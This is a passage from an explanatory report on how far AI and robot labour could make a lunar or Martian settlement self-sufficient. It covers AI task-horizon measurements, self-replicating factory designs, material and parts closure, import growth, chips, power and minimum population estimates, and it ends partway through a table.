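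Estimates at the long end of the scale are also uncertain. METR (2026) disclosed in January that it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. For Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR considers any estimate above 16 hours from this set of tasks unreliable.

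*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models remain weaker on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, but its staff found none of the tests useful.

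Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues that the horizon badly overstates what AI can do in real work. He cites OpenAI's records of its own research tasks, in which the length of task that AI completed 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. One company's internal data cannot settle the matter, but his explanation is plausible. Benchmark tasks are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check, while much real work lacks both features.

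Endurance is different from capability. A thermostat can run for years without supervision, and NASA's rovers get through their two weeks without commands by staying parked, but a robot-built base would have to keep working. If its machines did 20 jobs a day, each with a 99 per cent chance of success, they would do 280 jobs in a two-week blackout. They could expect about three failures, with only a 6 per cent chance of none. The base would survive if the machines could notice and fix each failure before it damaged something else. METR's horizon does not measure this ability, since a failed software task normally harms nothing outside the test. However capable the AI became, it also could not replace a broken bearing if there were no spares left.

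### What do expert planners expect?

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, included an appendix on AI in their strategy for sending people to Mars. The appendix, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Human Mars Exploration* (2026), is optimistic on the whole. It anticipates AI agents that act as a team of virtual support staff for astronauts, predicting breakdowns, tracking supplies and helping to plan the work. It expects self-driving machines to do a great deal on the surface, and suggests that remotely operated equipment like that already used in mines on Earth could make dangerous places underground accessible. Language models should eventually run on computers on Mars, but chips that can run them and withstand radiation will need further investment.

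The appendix also warns that a machine-learning system on another planet may meet conditions that were absent from its training. Its readiness rating could then fall on the scale engineers use for technology, which runs from a bare idea to proven equipment. A robot that had passed every test on Earth might in effect be a prototype again on Mars.

The National Academies see training as the main limitation for humanoid robots. Some jobs on Mars have no equivalent on Earth and are hard to simulate, so they propose that astronauts teach the robots these jobs on Mars. Engineers on Earth would use the results to train better software, and the robots would keep working after the crew had gone home. Robots that arrived before any people would have no teachers. They might learn by trial and error, breaking some equipment in the process, or practise first on the Moon, where an operator on Earth could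 guide them with a delay of seconds.

| Function | Best demonstration so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Perseverance's software assessed 88% of its route in one Martian year | Choosing its own destinations, freeing a stuck rover |
| Planning routes | A language model on Earth planned drives of 210 and 246 metres | Planning on Mars without engineers' checks |
| Making oxygen | 122 grams in 16 runs, at up to 12 grams an hour | About 1.3 kilograms an hour for two years, with storage |
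| Mining | Remotely operated machines in mines on Earth | Large-scale digging and processing on another world |
| Manual work | Optimus in early production on Earth | Durable hands, unaided work on unfamiliar tasks |
| Transport | Two Starship flights to orbit, one ship caught | Refuelling in orbit, landing on the Moon or Mars |
| Difficult decisions | Half of software tasks that take an expert 16 hours or more | High reliability with physical equipment |
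| Getting through a blackout | Rovers parked for two weeks | Two weeks of continuous work, with repairs |

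## How could a few machines grow into an industry?

A small set of machines on the Moon or Mars could grow into an industry if they could dig soil, refine it and build more machines to do the same work. The growth would compound, like interest on savings. If 100 tonnes of equipment doubled every year, there would be more than 100,000 tonnes after ten years, far more than anyone could afford to send by rocket.

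Since NASA's summer study of 1980, engineers have been designing industries that could grow from a few machines. A factory on the Moon cannot easily make every part of itself, and the engineers disagree about what to do about the parts it cannot make.

### What does closure measure?

If a factory made its own girders, pipes and furnaces but imported its motors and computers, it might have a closure of 90 per cent, meaning that it made nine-tenths of its mass on site. The single percentage hides several requirements, which Freitas and Zachary (1981) set out in a paper based on the NASA study:

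- Materials closure: the ground contains every chemical element the machines need, and the factory can extract enough of each.
- Parts closure: the factory can make and assemble every component, down to the ball bearings and chips.
- Energy closure: it can generate enough power for the work, in the right form.
- Information closure: it can direct the work without instructions from Earth.

The factory must also make enough of each part, fast enough. If it could make every kind of part but only one motor a year, it would hardly grow. A settlement needs materials, parts and energy closure before it can do without shipments, and if it also has information closure, it can do without controllers.

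Parts closure is difficult because a machine added to make a missing part has parts of its own, some of which may also be missing. Suppose a factory starts with 1,000 kinds of part, and making each kind requires, on average, half a new kind. The additions come to 500, then 250, then 125, and so on, bringing the total to 2,000. If the average is nine-tenths, the total is 10,000. If it is one or more, the list grows without limit, and no factory of any size could make all its own parts.

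Freitas and Zachary argue that the list must eventually stop growing, because Earth's industry as a whole already makes all its own machines. They add that nobody knows how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be. It might fit in a few rockets or need thousands of factories.

They could be more exact about materials. For each element, they calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil a factory must process to make one kilogram of machinery:

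R = O / (E × I)

where O is the element's share of the machinery, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which they took to be 93 per cent. If an element makes up 1 per cent of the machines but only 0.1 per cent of the soil, R is about 10.8. The factory can take all its elements from the same batch of soil, so the element with the highest R determines how much it has to dig.

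A factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry in the 1970s would need 2,984 kilograms of soil to supply all the materials for each kilogram of machinery. The NASA team's factory used only 18 elements and would need 45 kilograms. Yet both could pass 90 per cent closure with 14 kilograms or less. To get the last tenth of its materials, the 84-element factory would have to dig more than 200 times as much soil. Designers can avoid most of that digging by building machines from common elements, which is probably the most useful lesson of the calculation.

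### The lunar factory of 1980

The NASA team designed a circular factory about 120 metres across, which robots would take a year to set up after landing. Mobile robots would put up a temporary solar array and three radio beacons, which the other machines would use to work out their positions. Mining robots, which resemble front loaders, would level the ground. Five paving robots would then melt the soil with focused sunlight to make a floor of basalt slabs. The robots would install the main computer at the centre, raise a canopy of solar cells three or four metres above the floor, and set up the factory underneath.

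The factory would have three production sectors. The chemical sector would separate the soil into minerals and use hydrofluoric acid to extract metals and other elements. The fabrication sector would cast and machine parts and make electronics, and the assembly sector would store the parts, assemble them and inspect the results. Robots would use the finished assemblies to extend the factory at its edge or to make repairs. Meanwhile, the mining robots would dig a ring-shaped pit around the site and fill its inner side with waste so that the pavers could build over it.

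According to *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016), the 100-tonne seed included 12 tonnes of paving robots, 4.4 tonnes of mining robots and 4 tonnes of mobile assembly and repair robots. Two acid plants would weigh 1.25 tonnes each. The power estimate ran from 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts, a range too wide to be much use for planning. Freitas and Zachary also estimated that a complete description of the factory would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a cheap memory card.

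Once running, the factory would make 100 tonnes of its own components a year, enough for one copy of itself. If each factory built its copies alone, the number of factories would double every year. Freitas and Zachary thought they could multiply faster by working together. Two factories could finish a third in six months, three could finish a fourth in four months, and each new factory would start contributing sooner. On this schedule, output would reach about a million tonnes a year after ten years and more than 4 billion tonnes after 18, which Freitas and Zachary compared to humanity's annual industrial output. The factory would grow first and then switch to making useful products.

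The study's starting figures, however, were assumptions. The team chose 100 tonnes as a trial value, partly because four Apollo missions could have landed very roughly that much, and chose one year as a trial copying time. They then estimated what machinery would be needed to meet those figures. The very large totals therefore follow from an assumed doubling time, and Freitas and Zachary called their numbers crude estimates.

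Their method for reaching closure has held up better than their numbers. Designers list everything the factory contains and consumes, and compare that with everything the factory can produce. Where they find a gap, they add a machine to fill it or redesign the part so that existing machines can make it. Then they repeat the check, because each addition may have created new gaps. For example, a factory that makes motors needs wire, so it needs a machine to draw wire, and that machine needs dies hard enough to shape metal. The designers stop when they find no more gaps, or when they decide that the remaining parts are cheaper to import.

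### How quickly would imports grow?

In a growing industry, even a small import share becomes a large tonnage. If an industry starts with mass M0 and doubles every T years, its mass after t years is

M = M0 × 2^(t/T)

If its closure is c, the imports needed for all the new equipment are

(1 − c) × (M − M0)

A 100-tonne seed that doubles in mass every year for ten years grows to 102,400 tonnes, of which 102,300 are new. At 96 per cent closure, which is high by the standards of the early studies, Earth has to supply about 4,090 tonnes of that new mass, roughly a thousand times the cargo of NASA's planned robotic phase on the Moon. At 99.9 per cent closure, Earth has to supply about 102 tonnes, roughly the mass of the original seed.

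| Closure | Imports over ten years | Imports in the tenth year alone |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10,230 tonnes | 5,120 tonnes |
| 96% | 4,092 tonnes | 2,048 tonnes |
| 99% | 1,023 tonnes | 512 tonnes |
| 99.9% | 102 tonnes | 51 tonnes |
| 100% | None | None |

About half the imports arrive in the final year, because the industry adds as much equipment in its last doubling as in all the earlier ones together. So a programme could look cheap for most of a decade and then become unaffordable within two or three years.

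Improving closure from 96 to 99.9 per cent cuts imports by a factor of 40. But an industry that doubles every year grows 40-fold in a little over five years, and its imports are then as large as before. Only full closure permanently removes the need for imports.

Suppose instead that rockets deliver at most 100 tonnes of imported parts a year. That is enough for 2,500 tonnes of new equipment a year at 96 per cent closure, and 100,000 tonnes at 99.9 per cent. Either way, once the industry is big enough to use up every shipment, it stops doubling and adds the same amount each year. Whoever controls the shipments then controls the rate of growth. That control disappears at full closure, which is why the last few per cent matter so much for independence.

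Designers have economic reasons both to stop short of full closure and to pursue it. Freitas and Zachary concluded that it might well be cheaper to settle for 90 to 95 per cent closure and import the rest, because the last few per cent cost so much to achieve. A company that wanted only a small base would therefore probably leave it dependent on Earth. But Metzger and colleagues calculated that if a lunar industry kept growing exponentially, even its tiny computer chips would become too expensive to launch within a few decades. This would give a company that wanted a "self-growing city" a strong financial reason to make it independent.

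### Starting with crude machines

Metzger and colleagues, a group of NASA researchers, wanted to avoid launching a complete factory. Their first shipment of about 7.7 tonnes would contain five small excavators, two chemical plants, a metal refinery, a machine for making solar cells, eight 3D printers, three humanoid robots and a power station. This equipment could not copy itself, but it would make a second generation of cruder machines out of poor alloys. These would be 2.5 times as heavy as the originals because weak metal has to be thicker. Each later generation would make something better than itself. The group compares this to starting with machines of the 1700s and working up to the present, except that engineers on Earth already know how to make everything.

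| Generation | Mass compared with Earth-built equipment | Electronics | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same (built on Earth) | Complete machines imported | Operators on Earth or at a lunar outpost |
| 2 and 2.5 | 2.5 times | Imported, apart from a few crude components | Operators on Earth |
| 3 | 1.5 times | 90% local, chips imported | Operators, with trials of autonomy |
| 4 | Same | 95% local | Closely supervised robots |
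| 5 | Same | 99% local, including chips | Loosely supervised robots |
| 6 | Same | 100% local | Almost fully autonomous robots |

The third generation would also build 80 tonnes of construction equipment, which the fourth would use to put up dust-free laboratories for making chips. One such laboratory could supply the whole Moon. Metzger and colleagues avoid the word "self-replicator" because no single site would copy itself, just as no town on Earth makes everything it uses. The network of sites, however, would eventually need nothing from outside.

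A spreadsheet model of the plan has a fast version and a slow one. In the fast version, rockets land 41 tonnes on the Moon, and the industry grows to as much as 40,000 tonnes, with up to 100,000 humanoid robots. In the slow version, the machines work at half the rate, rockets land only 12 tonnes over about 20 years, and the industry reaches 156 tonnes, with 60 robots. At half the production rate, the final industry is therefore about 250 times smaller. Small differences in speed compound as the industry grows, so the model is much better for identifying which factors matter than for predicting the industry's final size.

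The plan depends heavily on several assumptions. The fast version needs each printer to make half a kilogram of parts an hour, but printers on sale at the time of the study managed only 0.10 to 0.15 kilograms. At that speed, a generation might need up to ten years to build the next one. The group expected to get round this by printing moulds and casting the parts. It also assumed that solar power would be available 70 per cent of the time, which is possible only on a few high ridges near the lunar poles. At 40 per cent, growth falls by more than a factor of ten. If the robots take three times as long to assemble things, the landed mass rises to about 83 tonnes, though allowing another six to eight years could keep it down.

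The group estimated that launching enough mass into low Earth orbit to land 12 tonnes on the Moon would cost about $0.5 billion, compared with $4 billion for the 100-tonne seed. Those figures exclude the costs of travelling from orbit to the Moon, developing the technology, and paying the people who would steer the robots for years.

Remote steering is also a reason the plan suits the Moon better than Mars. In the early generations, operators on Earth would work in a simulation of the site, and the robots would copy their movements about a second later. The light delay to Mars is too long for this, so the first robots there would need either people nearby or the autonomy that the lunar robots are supposed to develop only in later generations.

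### Bringing all the electronics at once

In *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023), David Jensen, a retired engineer, proposes sending robots' electronics from Earth rather than making chips in space. An 8.6-tonne package would land on Atira, an asteroid nearly five kilometres across, with a base station, four many-legged robots called spiders, and control units for about 3,000 more. The spiders would build the frames of new spiders from asteroid rock and fit the imported electronics into them. In his simulation, they turn much of the asteroid into the shell of a rotating space station in 12 years. Crews would then make the station habitable, eventually for about 700,000 people.

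Some 23,500 simpler machines, such as trucks, rock crushers and furnaces, would do most of the work. Springs, gears and cams would control them instead of computers, as in an eighteenth-century clockwork figure, and many would run on Stirling engines, which turn heat into motion. Clockwork can work even when made from impure metal with errors of a millimetre, whereas chips require very pure materials and far finer work. The spiders would wind the springs and adjust the levers.

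Jensen estimates that 95 to 99 per cent of the equipment's material would come from the asteroid. The rest would all arrive in the first package, and much of it is very light. The 3,000 control units weigh 700 grams each, or 2.1 tonnes in total, while a complete spider from Earth weighs 85 kilograms. If the spiders built at the asteroid weigh about the same, each tonne of control units is enough for about 120 tonnes of robots.

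Jensen's simulation also shows how exponential growth can stall long before the imports run out. A single spider needs 120 hours to build another, so the population grows quickly at first. After about 1,000 hours there are around 100 spiders, and the base station has reached its limit of seven building tiles an hour. From then on it can supply material for only about one new spider every two hours, however many spiders are waiting to build. At seven tiles an hour, making enough material for the station would take more than four million years. Jensen cut this to 12 years by tackling one bottleneck after another, adding machines that make tiles, then trucks to supply them, then crushers to supply the trucks.

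When the imported parts run out, the spiders cannot build any more equipment. Doubling the number of spiders from 3,000 to 6,000 would take as many new control units as the whole project had used up to then. A large stock of spare parts can look like full closure while it lasts. The asteroid would need no shipments for 12 years, but it would not be independent in any lasting sense, because nobody there could replace the electronics as they failed.

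### Motors and electronics from lunar minerals

The Canadian engineer Alex Ellery has tried to make some of the difficult parts of a self-replicating machine. He starts from RepRap, a 3D printer that can print the plastic parts of another RepRap but not its metal rods, motors, electronics or sensors. In *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?*, Ellery argues that a system that could make motors and controllers from local materials could make most other machines, because lathes, drills, pumps, rovers and printers are all controlled arrangements of motors.

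His first prototype used wires of a nickel-titanium alloy that shorten when heated. The plastic parts rubbed too much, and a metal version turned only about once a second because the wires had to cool between pulls. He then moved to an ordinary electric motor, whose core is made of thin steel layers with insulation between them to block stray currents. His team printed the steel layers, but had to join them with struts that would let those currents through. By 2017 the team had running motors with printed cores of plastic filled with iron particles, and a flat motor with printed coils, but people still assembled them by hand.

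Ellery chooses materials to suit the Moon. Iron would come from ilmenite, a common lunar mineral, by heating it with hydrogen to about 900 degrees Celsius:

FeTiO₃ + H₂ → Fe + TiO₂ + H₂O

An electric current would then split the water into oxygen and hydrogen, and the hydrogen would be reused. Steel would replace aluminium in structures. Kovar, an alloy of iron, nickel and cobalt, would replace copper in wiring, and electromagnets would replace permanent magnets made from rare metals. Nickel and cobalt are scarce in lunar soil, so the machines would have to mine the buried remains of iron asteroids. Carbon is scarce too, so he would use silicone plastics, and only where nothing else works. Making them requires chlorine, which would come from Earth as salt. He also sees this dependence on Earth as a deliberate limit on the machines' ability to copy themselves.

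For electronics, Ellery rules out chips because a chip factory costs about $10 billion and uses around 30 complex processes. He would go back to vacuum tubes, in which a heated electrode releases electrons inside a sealed bulb. The settlement could make them from nickel, tungsten, Kovar and glass. The tubes resist radiation better than chips, and one in a BBC transmitter worked for 232,592 hours, more than 26 years.

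Vacuum tubes are also bulky, and Colossus, the wartime British code-breaking computer, needed 2,400 of them. A settlement could hardly run a modern AI model on such hardware, so a design that uses tubes to improve parts closure may lose information closure. Ellery proposes replacing general-purpose computers with small, specialised circuits, printed for each task and modelled on networks of nerve cells. His team built one with two artificial neurons, and it steered a small robot around obstacles on a desk. This demonstrated the principle, but the circuit is very far from being able to run a mine.

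In *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting in Net Present Value* (2017), Ellery acknowledged that his team had not yet printed any electronics, but he expected a working prototype, similar to RepRap, within six years. He wrote that one complete self-copying machine on the Moon could grow to about a million in another six years. This assumes that every machine makes two copies every six months, so the population would double in less than four months, about three times as fast as NASA's seed. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), he still described self-replication as a near-term capability.

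| Design | First equipment from Earth | Growth | Electronics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas and Zachary | 100 tonnes | Doubles in a year or less | Made on site, or imported if cheaper |
| Metzger and colleagues | 7.7 tonnes, rising to a total of 12 to 41 | To between 156 and 40,000 tonnes | Imported at first, all local by the sixth generation |
| Jensen | 8.6 tonnes, with no later shipments | From 4 to 3,000 robots, plus 23,500 simpler machines | All imported in the first package |
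| Ellery | One complete self-copying machine | To about a million machines in six years | Vacuum tubes made from lunar materials |

### What could slow or stop the growth?

Nobody has built a factory that copies itself from raw materials. In 1980 the Japanese company Fujitsu FANUC was preparing to open a plant where robots, supervised by about 100 people, would make other robots, but a plant like that buys its steel and electronics from other firms. Earth's industry shows that full closure is physically possible, as the designers point out, but it is enormous and has billions of people to run it, so it is weak evidence that 100 tonnes of machinery could do the same.

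Breakdowns are a more immediate difficulty. The growth formula includes only new equipment, but machines also wear out, and the factory has to replace them before it can grow. Suppose the 100-tonne seed makes new equipment fast enough to double every year, but its equipment continuously wears out at a rate of 20 per cent a year. After ten years it reaches about 13,900 tonnes, less than a seventh of the 102,400 tonnes it would reach without losses. The factory also needs imported spares for the machines it repairs or replaces.

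The designers made some allowance for this. Freitas and Zachary included repair robots and a warehouse of parts, so that one failure would not stop the whole factory. Metzger and colleagues assumed that most machines would retire when the next generation was ready, even if they still worked. They also based some of their equipment on excavators and oxygen plants that engineers had tested outdoors, including on the Hawaiian volcano Mauna Kea. Those tests are useful evidence about size and output, but they took place in air and Earth's gravity.

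Jensen lists some of the remaining problems. Oil and grease evaporate in a vacuum, and there is no air to carry away waste heat. Dust clogs and scratches moving joints, and large temperature swings strain the metal. He expects further research to solve these problems, and he has only rough designs for most of his machines.

Energy could also hold back growth. Every new furnace needs its own power supply, so the industry has to make generators as fast as it makes everything else. At most sites on the Moon, solar panels produce no power during the two-week night, and sunlight on Mars is less than half as strong as on the Moon. Metzger and colleagues say their machines would make far more solar cells than the industry needed, which leaves a margin for failures. Ellery thinks simple solar cells made on the Moon would convert only 1 to 5 per cent of sunlight into electricity. He would instead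 use mirrors to heat metal until it gives off electrons, and store energy for the night in flywheels. In 2025 he suggested that lunar materials could also supply nuclear reactors.

Layout also limits growth. If identical factories stand side by side on flat ground, those in the middle soon have no room to expand, and only those at the edge can keep growing. The number of factories then rises roughly with the square of time instead of doubling repeatedly. Freitas and Zachary answer that good transport could keep supplying the interior, and that the factory could send new seeds to distant sites. This would work for a while, but it would require longer roads and more vehicles.

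Most of these replies imply that growth would be slower than planned. Metzger and colleagues make this point explicitly, noting that their industry could still reach its goal if each generation took longer. But an industry can grow slowly only if it builds machines faster than they wear out. One that could double in a year if nothing broke can lose a fifth of its equipment annually and still expand rapidly. If it needed ten years to double, it would add only about 7 per cent a year, and the same losses would make it shrink. Engineers could therefore learn a lot about whether a seed factory would grow by running its machines in dust and vacuum for several years and counting how many failed.

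## What would the settlement still need from Earth?

Robots need fewer supplies than people, but they still need spare parts. Gerut (2026), in *'Pure insanity'*, quotes Jim Cantrell, an early SpaceX executive, who thinks robots just need electricity and "a little bit of lubrication in the joints". That is roughly what a robot uses in a day, but over ten years it also needs new bearings, motors, seals, batteries and processors, and the machines that make those parts wear out too.

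### Surviving, replacing and growing

How long a settlement could manage without shipments depends on what it has to do in the meantime. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (Turyshev, 2026) derives three thresholds from equations for stocks and machinery.

The lowest threshold is survival. Suppose a settlement has a stock S of something essential, cannot operate with less than Smin, and each year uses D more than it produces. The number of years the stock lasts is

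(S − Smin) / D

If a settlement has 12 tonnes of lubricant, must keep 2 of them in its machines, and uses 1 tonne a year more than it can replace, its supply will last ten years. The whole settlement can last only until the first essential item runs out.

Replacing worn-out machinery is harder. If a settlement has K tonnes of machinery and a fraction d wears out each year, it has to make d × K tonnes a year to replace it. To grow its stock by a fraction g each year, it has to make (d + g) × K tonnes. Turyshev's example is a settlement of 1,000 people with 30 tonnes of equipment each, about 5 per cent of which wears out every year. It would need 1,510 tonnes of new equipment a year to stay the same size, and 1,810 tonnes to grow by 1 per cent. If it started with 3,000 tonnes and made only 1,000 tonnes a year, it would never get past 19,900 tonnes, because at that point equipment would wear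 out as fast as the settlement made it.

The settlement has to meet these conditions for each kind of part separately, since extra steel cannot make up for a missing sensor. Turyshev points out that a factory making 99 per cent of its own mass can still depend completely on the last 1 per cent.

Musk's test for Mars, in a post quoted by Not a Tesla App, is whether it "can grow by itself, even if supply ships from Earth stop coming". Taken literally, this is the growth threshold, the hardest of the three. In the usual short version, the city only has to survive after the ships stop coming. That version is ambiguous, because a city with full warehouses would pass for several years and then fail, while only a city that could replace everything it used would pass permanently. Handmer (2018), in *How to Industrialize Mars*, describes a "grace period" that starts at a few months or years and lengthens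 as local industry develops.

### How far would a stockpile go?

Suppose a settlement has 10,000 robots, each with one processor that lasts ten years on average. It uses 1,000 processors a year, so 50,000 spares last 50 years. If each processor weighs a kilogram with its circuit board, the spares weigh 50 tonnes, which might fit in a single large lander.

If the fleet doubles every two years, the new robots need processors too, and the same 50,000 spares run out after about 4.6 years. Doubling the stock would supply a fleet of constant size for another 50 years, but the growing fleet for only another 20 months.

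The 50-year figure also assumes that the spares don't deteriorate in storage and that they fail independently. If all 50,000 had the same design fault, the stock might be useless.

Repairing machines on site can save a lot of cargo. Turyshev considers a settlement that receives nothing for five years and has 20 machines, each of which runs for 30 years on average before failing. On average, about three would fail in that time, and the settlement would need eight spares for a 99 per cent chance of having enough. If a workshop could repair a broken machine in five weeks, one spare would be enough, though the workshop would need its own tools and parts.

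### Advanced chips

Chips are probably the hardest import to replace, and SpaceX does not plan to replace them at first. According to Gerut, SpaceX's regulatory filings describe lunar factories that would extract aluminium, titanium and silicon from the soil to build AI satellites, while the chips would come from Earth.

The Moon and Mars have plenty of silicon, but turning it into chips takes many steps. A plant first has to heat silicon dioxide with carbon to more than 1,000 kelvin (about 730 degrees Celsius), according to *Self-sustaining living habitats in extraterrestrial environments* (2024). It then removes almost every foreign atom, grows the silicon into a single crystal and slices the crystal into wafers. A lithography machine then projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Other machines etch away the exposed pattern, add traces of other elements and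 lay down metal wiring. The plant repeats this for dozens of layers, each of which has to line up with the one below. Because a speck of dust can ruin a chip, the plant also needs extremely clean rooms and constant inspection.

Few companies can make chipmaking machines. In *Elon Musk*, a February 2026 interview by Patel, Musk said that today's chip factories basically all use machines from about five companies. His planned chip plant, TeraFab, would have to start by buying from them. Those companies buy lenses, lasers, pumps and very pure chemicals from many others. To make advanced chips independently, a settlement would have to reproduce much of that supply chain as well as the plant.

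The settlement could start with cruder chips. Metzger and colleagues propose building lithography machines on the Moon that run on chips from Earth and make the next chips locally. These early chips would have fewer transistors than Earth's but would be adequate for simple lunar equipment. A hobbyist's home-made lithography machine gives this some support. It can print details of about 300 nanometres, roughly the industry's standard in the mid-1990s, according to a press article quoted in *Chip Fabrication*, a thread on a Mars forum. But a hobbyist on Earth can order wafers, gases and chemicals, which a settlement would have to make.

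Chips of that kind could control a pump, a furnace or a robot's arm, but they would be of little use for running advanced AI. A mid-1990s processor had a few million transistors, while a modern AI chip has more than 100 billion. Matching one modern chip's transistor count would take tens of thousands of old chips, which would still be slower and use far more electricity. A settlement might therefore be able to replace its machines' simple controllers long before it could replace the computers that run their AI.

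Other designs avoid making chips. *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (2020) proposes bringing computers, sensors, radios and the laser optics for 3D printers from Earth, because machines that could make them would be too large and complex for the probe to copy. Jensen's clockwork machines also avoid the need to make chips.

Space has some advantages for chip-making. Via Satellite's *Space Is Coming for Silicon* (2026) cites a review of 160 semiconductor crystals grown in near-weightlessness between 1973 and 2016. At least one measure of quality improved in 86 per cent of the materials with data. *Six Hypotheses for Accelerating the Lunar Economy* (2024) suggests that the Moon's low gravity might be a useful compromise, allowing better and larger wafers with equipment similar to Earth's. Better crystals would not make it easier to pattern circuits onto the wafers, however.

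Lithography machines are hard to build even on Earth, where one Dutch company, ASML, makes nearly all of the most advanced ones. Metzger and colleagues expected that after another couple of decades of progress, robots would build lithography machines on the Moon as easily as people do on Earth. Better robots would provide the labour, but they would still need lenses, lasers and pure materials to build the machines.

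### Tools, chemicals and power

Precision parts are a smaller obstacle than chips, because a settlement could learn to make them without a global industry, though slowly. Handmer examined the parts list of a robot arm and expects a Mars workshop to make the heavy, simple structure first, then the fasteners, bearings and motors, and finally the electronics. Bearings have to be hard, round and smooth, and motors often need unusual magnets and very pure copper. A settlement could use larger, cruder versions that are somewhat less efficient. It could also improve its own tools, as workshops on Earth once did. For example, machinists can make a very flat reference plate without a better one to copy, by grinding three plates against each other in turn.

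Most of the necessary elements are available, though often in low concentrations. Metzger and colleagues expect to get the Moon's scarce carbon and nitrogen from ice near its poles, but describe this ice as limited. On Mars, carbon is easy to get from the air. Low concentrations require much more digging. Turyshev estimates that a plant extracting 100 tonnes of water a year has to process 2,500 tonnes of soil if the soil is 5 per cent ice, and 12,500 tonnes if it is 1 per cent.

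A settlement can recycle acids, solvents and catalysts, but small losses add up. Turyshev describes a settlement that uses four tonnes of water a day. If it recovers 98 per cent, a reserve of 200 tonnes lasts about seven years without resupply. At 99.9 per cent, the reserve lasts 137 years. The same arithmetic applies to any chemical that the settlement cannot make. Turyshev also models a factory that makes all 100 tonnes of a product that a settlement needs each year. The factory would still need about 16 tonnes of imported materials and spare parts annually.

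Local industry could make supports, shielding and eventually cables for the power system, but Turyshev expects early settlements to import solar cells, reactors, nuclear fuel and power electronics. Of these imports, solar cells are the most likely to be made locally later, because they are much simpler than computer chips. Salotti (2020), in *Minimum Number of Settlers for Survival on Another Planet*, assumes that they need replacing after about 15 years. Making its own equipment would raise the average power use of Turyshev's settlement of 1,000 people from 11.8 to 19.5 megawatts.

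### Software, AI and money

Software and designs are the easiest things to bring because one copy can serve every machine. A settlement could carry a large library of blueprints, manuals and program code from the start. The library would be less useful for new problems, such as an alloy that cracks only in Martian cold. Turyshev argues that a fair test of independence must count advice from Earth, software checks and measuring standards as outside support. AI systems could replace some of the engineers giving this advice if the systems could run experiments and learn from the results.

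An AI model is a file that a settlement could copy freely, but running it takes imported chips and a lot of electricity. Musk told Patel that 330,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors need about a gigawatt, including cooling and reserves. At that rate, all 19.5 megawatts of power in Turyshev's settlement would run about 6,400 of them. This could be enough to direct a fleet of robots, but it is a small fraction of what AI companies now use to train their largest models. A settlement that lost contact with Earth could probably keep its existing AI running, and perhaps adjust it, for years before it could train a comparable replacement.

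The settlement would need income from Earth until it could make everything it needed. Donofrio and Kirk (2021), in *Plan for Building a 1000 Person Martian Colony*, assume that freight to Mars will cost $500 a kilogram. At that price, shipping the 1,810 tonnes of equipment in Turyshev's example would cost about $900 million a year, or $900,000 per resident, excluding the price of the equipment itself. The settlement could try to pay with exports, but Donofrio and Kirk leave open whether a colony would be economically viable.

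Cheaper rockets could delay self-sufficiency. Turyshev notes that they make it easier to start a settlement but also make imports more competitive with local products. A company that cared only about cost might keep shipping bearings to Mars long after robots there could make them.

### What would human residents add?

People would add food, medicine and skilled care to the list. According to Turyshev, 1,000 residents eat about 226 tonnes of dry food a year. Greenhouses could replace imported food, but a failed crop takes months to regrow, so the settlement would need about 74 tonnes stored to cover a 120-day interruption. Residents would also need a complete diet, and microbial protein does not supply every vitamin.

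Medicines weigh very little, but there are many kinds, most of them expire, and each has to be made by its own chemical process. A settlement might make a few common drugs and go without the rest. Skilled labour is a similar problem, because a small town may need a surgeon only a few times a year. AI systems could help with diagnosis and robots might eventually perform surgery, but the settlement would then depend on machines instead of specialists. A settlement without people would have none of these needs, so it could become independent sooner.

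### How many people would a self-sufficient Mars settlement need?

Published estimates of the minimum population for a settlement range from a few dozen people to a million, largely because they measure different things. *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (2023) simulated settlers with different skills and personalities over 28 years. It counted a colony as stable if it stayed at ten people or more, or recovered within 18 months of falling below that. *Challenges for the human immune system after leaving Earth* reports that the minimum starting population in the simulation was 22. But supply ships arrived every 18 months in the simulation, so 22 is not an estimate of how many people a colony would need to survive without Earth.

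Salotti's estimate of 110 people does assume that help from Earth has stopped. He compares the hours of work that survival requires with the hours that settlers have available, which he puts at 31.25 per cent of their time after allowing for sleep, meals, children and old age. Larger groups need less work per person because they can share equipment and specialise. For each activity, he divides the hours a lone settler would need by a sharing factor,

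s = n^a

where n is the number of settlers and a depends on the activity. Producing metal would take a lone settler 5,640 hours per Martian year. With a at 0.6, the factor for 110 people is about 17, so each would spend about 336 hours. Salotti adds up all the activities and finds that the work first fits into the available time at 110 people.

He assumes his settlers can survive without computers or robots, since modern tools last only about ten years and are hard to replace. They would make glass, iron, clothes and solar cells, and would take centuries to develop a modern society. He calls the result a rough estimate, and most of the hours and sharing factors behind it are his own judgements.

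Handmer, by contrast, wants to keep modern industry. He looked for countries that can make nearly everything themselves, from ships to computers, and concluded that this takes a population in the hundreds of millions. Cuba, with 11 million people and strong reasons to be self-sufficient, has not managed it. He thinks Mars might do it with a million people, which is also Musk's goal, after 50 to 100 years of transport and building, if machines made each person about 100 times as productive. Handmer's comparison probably overstates the labour required, because a country's industry also makes many goods that a settlement could do without.

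A further estimate, relayed by *Mars Colonization*, comes from the astronomer Chris Impey, who puts the minimum for long-term survival at 5,000.

| Estimate | People | Main assumption | How AI labour would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* | 22 | Regular deliveries from Earth | Robots could cover for lost workers, but the deliveries would continue |
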